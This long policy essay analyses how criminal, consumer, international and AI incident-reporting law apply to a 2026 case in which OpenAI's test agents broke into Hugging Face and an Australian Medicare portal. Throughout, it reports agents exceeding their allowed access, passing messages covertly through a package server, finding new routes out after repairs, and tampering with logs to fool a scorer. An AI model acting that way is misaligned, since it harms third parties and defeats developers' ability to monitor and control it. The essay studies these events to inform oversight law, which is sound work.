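Prime Minister Anthony Albanese sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Australia had territorial jurisdiction because its Criminal Code covers computer offences whose results occur in Australia. However, the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends to cause the access and knows it is unauthorised. The agent had been doing research, not a hacking test, so it is even harder than in July to find someone who intended a break-in.

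On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review but withheld the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent by the company's leaders, but they must show that the associate committed bribery or did something that would amount to it. A hacking offence drafted the same way would fail if the "associate" were an AI model, because a model has no legal state of mind. Parliament would have to define the underlying act by what happened, such as access without permission.

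### Official investigations in 2026

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August with 14 other state attorneys general. A victim needs no legal basis to report a break-in, and the FBI can open an inquiry based on an allegation that someone has committed a federal crime. The FBI declined to comment in July, so it is unclear what it did with the report.

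The 15 states wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws. They told the company to preserve its records, warning of penalties in any later lawsuit if it did not. They also asked it to stop the kind of test that had led to the intrusion, but a state would have needed a court order to enforce that request.

Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the July intrusion to include incidents in which OpenAI's "models or agents" engaged in unauthorised access, so it does not need to settle whether a person did. None of its 16 requests depends on intent, but several would produce evidence of what people knew, such as the request for the names of all employees who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. According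 to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), the investigation is also meant to establish whether OpenAI poses a continuing risk to the state's citizens.

California's attorney general had an additional basis. He had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Whether OpenAI kept those commitments does not depend on whether anyone intended to hack. His office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office sued in November.

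The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on 14 October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) quotes the agency confirming that they concerned potential consumer protection violations. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair, regardless of the company's state of mind, if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

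The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* reports that officials in Europe discussed the incidents with both companies. It does not mention a legal basis for these discussions, but officials do not need one to talk to a company. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking for answers (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Congress may seek information to legislate, whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

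| Authority | Step | Legal basis | Did the step require intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Received Hugging Face's report | Power to investigate federal crimes | No, but a hacking charge would |
| 15 state attorneys general | Letter demanding records and a halt to tests | Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, cited in general terms | No |
| Alabama | Subpoena | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | No |
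| California | Subpoena | The attorney general's investigative powers, with the restructuring agreement in the background | No |
| FTC | Civil investigative demands | Consumer protection law | No |
| European officials | Talks with the companies | None reported | No |
| Australia | Review, and advice on a police referral | Executive power, and the Criminal Code for any charge | No, but a charge would |

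American authorities easily compelled answers from OpenAI without proving that anyone had intended the break-in. Consumer law gave them that power because OpenAI sells products to the public. Applying consumer law to an internal test whose victim was another company is a little strained. The argument would be weaker still against a laboratory with no customers, and it would not work at all against a government laboratory. The demands for answers also came weeks after the agents had stopped.

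### State responsibility and due diligence

A state is not usually responsible to other states for a private company's conduct. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts and governments widely treat as a guide to customary law. A state is responsible for its own organs, and for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. OpenAI, for its own research, ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so on the known facts the United States did not breach any duty to Australia through the agent's actions.

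The articles contain no general requirement of intent. If the agent had escaped from a national laboratory, the state would be responsible for the intrusion, provided that it breached one of the state's obligations. This would be true even if staff had disobeyed orders, because a state is responsible for officials who exceed their authority. A plea of *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond the state's control, would be unlikely to succeed, because the plea is unavailable to a state whose own conduct caused the situation.

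A state can also be responsible for what it fails to prevent. The Corfu Channel case (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 people died. Although the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

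This duty of due diligence suits autonomous misbehaviour better than the rules on attribution, since it does not require anyone to identify who caused the harm. But it covers only what a state knows about, and nothing public suggests that the American government knew about the agent in the Medicare portal in June. After a summer of disclosures the government knows much more about the general danger, but that may not be enough, because the Albanian case concerned a particular minefield. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. A group of UN experts listed it among voluntary norms in 2015, and the United States has doubted that it is law.

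### Can an unintended act be an armed attack?

The UN Charter permits a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Copying source code from Hugging Face or files from a health portal falls far below that level. If an agent crashed aircraft or caused deaths by shutting down hospitals, that might qualify.

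Authorities differ on whether such harm would have to be deliberate. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), where the United States claimed to have acted in self-defence against Iran, the Court asked whether Iran had aimed a missile specifically at the United States and whether it had laid a mine intending to harm a particular American ship. That suggests purpose matters. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took the opposite view. They would classify a spying operation that unexpectedly does grave damage to another state's infrastructure as an armed attack based on its effects alone.

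The experts' approach lets a victim defend itself without first establishing the other side's intent, and a military model that went wrong could kill as many people as one that followed orders. But the approach also risks starting a war over a laboratory error. Any response still has to be necessary and proportionate, so if the state that runs the model admits the fault and switches the model off, force is no longer necessary. This requirement prevents war only if the state comes forward quickly. OpenAI took eight days to come forward after the Hugging Face lockout, and nearly three months after the Medicare breach.

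A victim may also be wrong about what it is facing. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the aircraft for an attacking fighter. Lawyers still dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake makes such an act lawful. A victim that finds 17,000 hostile-looking commands in an anonymous log could easily mistake an AI's misbehaviour for a deliberate attack.

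### Necessity without a wrongdoer

A state takes countermeasures when it breaks an obligation to another state in order to make that state stop a breach of its own. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has done wrong, but a state can plead necessity even if no other state has. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may depart from an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, and it cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger.

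The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and began spilling oil. After salvage failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. Nobody had to show that Liberia or the ship's owner had done anything wrong.

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical Japanese hospital case has moved on to the national power grid and is still running in Finland. If Japan disabled the Finnish servers remotely, it might breach Finland's sovereignty, but necessity could excuse the breach. The hardest condition to meet would be that disabling the servers was "the only way" to stop the agent, since a telephone call to the data centre would usually be enough. Japan could rely on the plea only if nobody answered, or if the agent moved faster than the Finnish authorities could act. Even then, it might owe compensation to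 the owners of unrelated data on the machines. The plea would have failed in the Hugging Face intrusion because no state's essential interest was in grave peril and Modal shut the agents out on request.

### If the model had been Chinese

Schneier predicted that there would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, but much of the law would have been the same. American prosecutors would still have had to prove that a person intended the access. China would not have been responsible for a private company's test unless the state had directed or controlled it, and the damage would have been far too small to count as an armed attack.

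The government could, however, have used its powers over foreign actors. The President could have treated the company's testing as a threat from abroad and frozen its American assets. Intelligence agencies could have monitored its staff in China more widely, although a FISA order against the company as a foreign power would still have required evidence that Beijing directed and controlled it. The United States could also have expelled diplomats or restricted trade, since unfriendly acts that break no obligation need no legal justification. All of these powers depend on where the developer is, not on what anyone intended. Schneier is therefore right that the developer's nationality matters more than the agents' conduct in determining which tools the government can use.

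He predicts a political crisis, but the Medicare breach suggests that a foreign developer's involvement is not enough to cause one. An American agent entered an Australian government system, and its developer took months to report it. Albanese called this "unacceptable" and ordered a review, but Australia, unlike China, is an American ally. Even so, the July intrusion did not simply set China against the United States. Hugging Face analysed it with a Chinese open model, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out, though some Chinese coverage treated it as another case of dangerous American AI losing control, according to ChinaTalk.

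Official language gives some support to the prediction. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI came forward, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, told businesses about "testing conducted by OpenAI" in which models had "accessed" Hugging Face. This wording is mild, and the agency would probably have used harsher words about a laboratory in Beijing.

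## How AI incident-reporting laws define misbehaviour by a model

None of the powers that American officials used against OpenAI in 2026 came from a law written for AI incidents. California already had such a law, SB 53, but it mainly requires developers to report. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the intrusion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's comparison of the three, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and the other two follow on 1 January 2027. Only SB 53 could therefore have applied in July.

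### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Each law requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or unauthorised changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
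- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording.

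Unlike theft of weights, catastrophe and loss of control, deception of the developer does not require harm to have already happened. It is defined by what the model did, whether or not a person ordered or intended it, so it is the closest that any of the three laws comes to naming autonomous misbehaviour. The California legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 still follow the older division, attributing catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". An agent that deceives its developer to get a better score does not fit either category.

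The laws also cover only large models. A model counts as "frontier" only if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it, so a capable agent trained with less computing could deceive its developer in the same way without triggering a mandatory report. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the threshold, starting by 1 January 2027.

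### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
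- Evade the control of its developer or user.
- Act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

The last clause avoids the question of a model's intent by substituting a person for the model. An official decides whether a person who did what the model did would have committed a crime. The model need not be conscious or a legal person. Paul Ohm made the same substitution at the Senate hearing in September, when he replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

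Imagining a person in the model's place does not completely remove the mental element, because murder and theft are partly defined by what the offender was thinking. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's electricity cuts the power to a ward to meet an energy target, and 60 patients die. A person who knew this would kill the patients could be guilty of murder, but a person who reasonably believed the ward was empty would not be. SB 53 does not specify which of these people the official should imagine. The natural solution is to give the imaginary person the information that the agent had, which investigators might find in its chain of thought. They would then need to establish what the agent had registered, but not whether it experienced anything. Legislators could also adopt Ayres and Balkin's proposed presumption that the agent intends whatever was reasonably foreseeable.

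The clause in SB 53 lists cyberattacks separately from conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it, so nobody has to consider the mental element of a hacking offence. However, SB 53 does not define "cyberattack", and a developer could argue that an attack needs a hostile attacker. Under that reading, the word would cover almost nothing, because the clause applies only when no human is meaningfully supervising the model.

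If 40 patients had died instead of 60, the incident would not be a catastrophe under SB 53. It would still be reportable if it was a "loss of control", a term the statute does not define.

### The July intrusion and deception of the developer

The July intrusion caused no deaths or bodily injuries and cost far less than $1 billion, so only deception of the developer could have made it reportable. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the intrusion against that definition within days of OpenAI's announcement. They concluded that reporting was arguably not required, because all the elements had to be present and each was uncertain.

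**Deceptive techniques.** The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information, which Arnold and Llerena thought might count as deception. But the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide anything.

The August investigation largely settled that point. Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to trick the scorer. OpenAI could still argue that its agents had tried to fool a grading program and not "the frontier developer". This argument is weak for the logs, because a developer's controls and monitoring consist mostly of software, and a model that tries to falsify what the software records is trying to mislead the company that relies on it. The argument is stronger for the scorer, which measures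 performance and is not obviously a control.

Deception by a model is reportable only if it occurs **outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour**. This exception spares researchers from reporting each time they provoke a model into deceiving them in order to study the behaviour. The intrusion began in an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena noted that OpenAI had designed it to elicit hacking of a practice target, not an attack on a real company. The agents' instructions support this reading because they limited each agent to one specified flaw, so the test of hacking skill was not also designed to elicit deception of OpenAI.

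Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its mistakes potentially more serious, and they saw a large gap between an intrusion that hurt nobody and an event that kills dozens of people.

The August reports described hundreds of agents cooperating, obtaining administrator-level access to another company's systems, and finding a new way onto the internet after OpenAI had closed the old one. This is some evidence that future agents could evade control during a much worse attack. But the statute sets no baseline for judging whether an increase in risk is material. Suppose a developer had put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by its models at 1 in 100,000, and raised its estimate to 1 in 10,000 after the intrusion. The new estimate would be ten times higher, but the increase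 would be less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Under the statute, a regulator could reasonably call that increase material, and the developer could reasonably disagree.

California took the narrower view. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The August findings make deception much easier to show, but a developer that cited the last element as its reason for not reporting would still have a reasonable defence.

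Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the definition is circular. Officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous that was, but the developer is required to file one only if both are already established. The July intrusion supports this objection, since it took six days of work at OpenAI, with access that the company granted voluntarily, to show how far the agents had gone to conceal their methods.

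Under one proposal, reporting would depend on how much the government or the public could learn about risk from an event. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures would be candidates for reporting. Loss of control and theft of a model would be reportable even if they did no harm.

A threshold that low could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and few officials would want a separate notice of each attempt. They suggest that companies could report many events periodically and in aggregate, reporting only the most severe ones quickly, and that regulators could drop a type of event once they understood it. This would work for ordinary reward hacking, but the agency would need rulemaking authority and staff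 who can tell a new kind of cheating from a familiar one.

### Wording that legislators dropped

Two earlier texts described autonomous misbehaviour more directly. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of "safety incidents", the first of which was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The New York legislature used the same phrase in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. According to the New York State Senate's text, the later amendment repealed that version and replaced it with one that follows the wording of California's enacted law.

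The July intrusion would have matched the dropped phrase without any argument about deception, because nobody had asked the agents to enter Hugging Face. Both earlier texts also listed the critical failure of a developer's controls, but neither would have guaranteed a report, because each required evidence that the incident had increased the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, has said Newsom should have kept the original draft. That draft described the conduct better than SB 53 does, but it shared the weakness of requiring evidence of increased risk. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

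### European and international definitions

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by its effects. The term covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model's aims don't matter. The thresholds are far lower than California's, since one death is enough, but a break-in that only exposes source code does not clearly fit any of the four.

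The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives them five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples of such breaches include the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. This wording covers both the theft of a model and a model copying itself out, so a developer can file the report before knowing which occurred. Developers are also expected to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which is much more than the short statement that SB 53 requires.

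Scope is the larger obstacle in Europe. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion would probably apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the intrusion. OpenAI would have had more trouble applying it to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions of an "AI incident", an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The agents' use of the package server as a message board in May was at least a hazard, because it showed that they could get round the separation between sandboxes. The three state laws have no general category for such near misses. But the OECD's definitions are for collecting comparable data and do not require any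 company to report anything.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) do record who or what caused a harm. Their AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from other publications, sorts each risk by three questions about its cause:

| Question | Possible answers | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Which entity caused it? | Human, AI, other or unclear | AI, for the break-in itself |
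| Was it intentional? | Intentional, unintentional, other or unclear | Intentional for the agents, unintentional for OpenAI |
| When did it occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other or unclear | Before deployment for the research model, after it for GPT-5.6 Sol |

MIT's taxonomy can class a risk as both "AI" and "intentional", so it has a place for autonomous misbehaviour, which the division into attacks and accidents does not. MIT calls a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This is close to the functional sense of intent and makes no claim about consciousness. It is unclear whose goal counts, though, because the agents expected to enter Hugging Face and OpenAI did not expect them to. An incident form based on the taxonomy would need to ask about intent separately for the model and for the people responsible for it.

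The taxonomy's first version, from 2024, also shows that researchers had paid little attention to harm during testing. The source documents placed about 65% of its 777 risks after deployment and only 10% before it.

### Loss of control

The hospital agent that cut the power to a ward shows why "loss of control" needs a definition. If the agent had permission to switch circuits off and nobody tried to stop it, lawyers could argue that the hospital never lost control of it, even if patients died. Three influential reports each define the term differently.

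Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, use the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They are concerned with emergency planning, so they include failures that people may still be able to reverse.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed grading loss-of-control events by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to end. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to correct. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe harm that people can eventually contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

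The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets the strictest threshold. It describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Can people still regain control? | The July intrusion |
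|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Consequences must be unintended and potentially catastrophic | Yes | Arguable, depending on how much worse it could have become |
| Apollo Research | Yes, in varying degrees | Yes, except in strict loss of control | Probably a deviation |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No | Hardly or not at all | No, because OpenAI could stop the runs |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Yes, death or bodily injury | Not specified | Not reportable |

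The California attorney general's complaint counts more than 80 losses of control. That count makes sense only if the term includes brief and reversible episodes, and it would be zero under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. A law that adopted that definition would require developers to report incidents only when reporting could no longer help much. Apollo's scale is more useful for responders because a deviation can be an early sign of something worse, although someone still has to judge how severe the deviation is while the agent is running.

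### What officials may do with a report

If the July intrusion had been reportable, these are the deadlines that OpenAI would have faced under each law:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
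| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

OpenAI announced its role within about a day of tracing the intrusion to its agents, faster than any of these laws would have required. But after internally recording the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, it took 29 days to email the responsible agency. Even if that breach had qualified, the reporting rules would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australians, because reports go to officials, not victims. CIRCIA, by contrast, requires the organisation that suffers the incident to report it.

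All three state laws set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The laws give that authority no new powers.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, to review the reports it receives of critical safety incidents. The office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year. SB 53's reporting provisions do not let the office demand an agent's transcripts, enter a laboratory or order a developer to stop a run.

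The limited powers in SB 53 were a deliberate choice. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the law as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends it as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to rules that may soon be out of date. The report adds that California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The need for evidence is a good reason to delay detailed safety standards, but it is less persuasive about emergencies, when officials have to act on whatever evidence they have.

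Legislators' stated aims became more modest as the law spread from California to New York. California's legislature expected reports to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while the matching sentence in New York's law has only "monitor effectively". New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This rule resembles a licensing requirement, but New York's statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. A developer whose agents had escaped could keep its statement current by filing accurate paperwork and paying its share of the office's costs.

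The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act it can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026, but they are for supervising products on the market. They are poorly suited to an experiment inside a laboratory because the Act excludes research before release.

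On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents exchanging messages through the package server and let the run continue. Even if SB 53 had required the company to report this, the law's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

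## Whether response law needs a separate category

When OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents exchanging messages on 27 June, no law required them to stop the run, and no official had a clear power to order it. Lawmakers could fill that gap by making autonomous misbehaviour a third category in response law, beside attack and accident. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Response law gives out powers partly according to cause.
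2. Autonomous misbehaviour has a cause of its own kind.
3. Responders who treat it as an attack or an accident respond worse than they otherwise could.
4. A new category would work better than triggers that depend on effects alone.

### Powers that depend on cause

The definitions that trigger a response mostly ignore cause, so a break-in by an AI model already counts as a cyber incident. Difficulties arise later, when officials want to search a developer's systems or halt its agents. Some response powers depend on cause. The FBI takes over a transport accident investigation only if there are signs of an intentional crime, a criminal search warrant requires evidence of a probable crime, and the foreign intelligence and sanctions statutes require a foreign link.

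The cause of an incident explains only the difficulty with searches, which become harder to justify as the evidence of a crime weakens. Halting the agents is difficult whatever the cause, because federal law appears to have no quick procedure for ordering a private company to switch off a model. A new incident category would not create that procedure. Congress would have to write the power separately, and it could do so without adding a category.

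### The model as the company's tool

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the non-profit Abundance Institute, rejects the idea that these incidents have a special cause. He told a House hearing on 2 December that they "trace back to human decisions" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Staff chose how to isolate the agents, what access to give them and which goals they would pursue, and Chilson argued that the law can require reasonable care in such choices.

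That describes July well, and a court deciding who should pay may need nothing more. But human decisions also lie behind burst pipelines and bombings, and responders still distinguish the two because they develop differently. A corroded pipe does not react when engineers close a valve, whereas a bomber who is blocked may pick a new target, though the threat of prison might deter him. OpenAI's agents found new routes as a bomber would, but the threat of prosecution could not have deterred them, and the surest way to stop them was for OpenAI to switch them off. Responders can plan for that combination, so for them autonomous misbehaviour is a distinct kind of cause, even if it is not one for assigning blame.

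At the same hearing Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where existing laws, such as the CFAA and the statutes against fraud and theft, are inadequate before considering new ones. Besides the CFAA's requirement of intent, the main inadequacy is speed. Chilson urged the Federal Trade Commission to act more aggressively, but the agency's demands for documents reached OpenAI three months after the intrusion ended. Consumer law can penalise a company for misleading the public about its precautions, but it is far too slow to stop agents that are still running.

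Even *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework written specifically for AI emergencies, keeps the older division. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, which have causes such as unplanned coordination among many agents. The July intrusion had features of both, since nobody planned the agents' cooperation and the agents then worked around OpenAI's repairs. Gruetzemacher accepts that the types can overlap but recommends different measures for each, so responders would still need a rule for an incident that belongs to both.

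### What each label leads responders to do

| | Attack | Accident | Autonomous misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what responders look for | A hostile person or state | A faulty part or procedure | The organisation running the model |
| Whom they contact first | Police and intelligence agencies | The manufacturer or a safety regulator | AI developers, who can check their own runs |
| What they may neglect | Stopping the runs at their source | Other copies of the model, and new routes after a repair | The possibility that a person did direct the model |
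| Worst likely mistake | Retaliating against the wrong party | Waiting for a full diagnosis while the harm continues | Halting an innocent company's work |

The events of July provide some evidence for the first two columns. Hugging Face looked for a hacker, and the runs at OpenAI continued for six days after the lockout. Earlier, OpenAI had repaired its package server and resumed its tests, and agents soon found another way out.

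The labels explain only part of what happened. Hugging Face's repairs were right whoever was responsible, and by OpenAI's account, the leaders who resumed the tests did not understand what the message board meant. The on-call staff's decision on 27 June is better evidence that the labels mattered, because a rule to stop first and investigate afterwards might have changed it. OpenAI's planned protocol for misalignment may contain such a rule, which a company can adopt without waiting for legislation.

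### RAND's exercise

No government retaliated for the July intrusion. To see how officials might respond to something much worse, RAND ran an exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played senior members of the National Security Council advising the President. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

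In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

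The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- **China:** They would treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** They would build a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **A rogue AI agent:** They would cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

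Participants saw mobilising against China and asking for its close cooperation as mutually exclusive. They also leaned towards stronger and more disruptive action when they did not know whether further attacks were coming. A government that wrongly suspected China could therefore lose the partner it most needed.

Some measures, which participants called "no-regret" options, made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Participants also wanted a way to determine whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional, although the rogue agents in their own scenario would not have fitted either category well.

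The exercise is good evidence that what officials believe about the cause of an incident changes what they want to do. It is weaker evidence for a new category, because RAND did not compare groups that had such a category in their plans with groups that did not. The researchers also wrote the scenario to emphasise loss of control, and invited many participants because of their work on AI. The options conflicted mostly over diplomacy and war, which were never at stake in July.

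### Deciding before anyone knows the origin

RAND's first turn also illustrates an objection to the new category. Officials had to advise the President before they knew the cause, so a power that required proof of autonomous misbehaviour would have been useless to them. Hugging Face was in the same position until OpenAI came forward.

The objection succeeds against a rule that requires certainty. Officials often act on suspicion, however, and the amount they need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose that a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the suspicion is correct. The measure is worthwhile if the probability p that the suspicion is correct satisfies

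p > C / L

Suppose an intrusion of unknown origin will cause another $20 million in damage unless someone stops it. Asking ten AI developers to check their runs might cost $20,000 in staff time, which is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that one of them is responsible and would stop its agents. Ordering one developer to pause all its agents for a day might cost $5 million, which is worthwhile only if there is more than a 25% chance that its agents are responsible. Retaliation requires far more certainty, because a mistake could start a war.

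A law could therefore let officials ask questions and preserve evidence on slight suspicion, but require stronger grounds for an order to stop. Transport law already sets a lower threshold for preserving evidence than for giving the FBI priority.

Knowing the cause of an incident would not be enough to ensure a prompt response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 participants played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. The participants knew that criminals were responsible, but without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Somani and colleagues had found the same lack of thresholds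 for loss of control. Both findings are reasons to settle in advance how serious an event must be to count as a crisis, which lawmakers can do with or without a new category.

### Whether the label would excuse developers

A company might welcome a legal category that describes its failure as the model's misbehaviour. Senator Josh Hawley raised this worry at a hearing on 30 September, which LaCasse describes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and immediately add, "But we're not responsible for it".

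A legal category would not create that excuse, because a company whose staff did not intend the access already has it under the CFAA. Legislators can address the excuse directly. The Hawley-Murphy bill would do so for hacking offences, and California's AB 316 bars companies from arguing in civil suits that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

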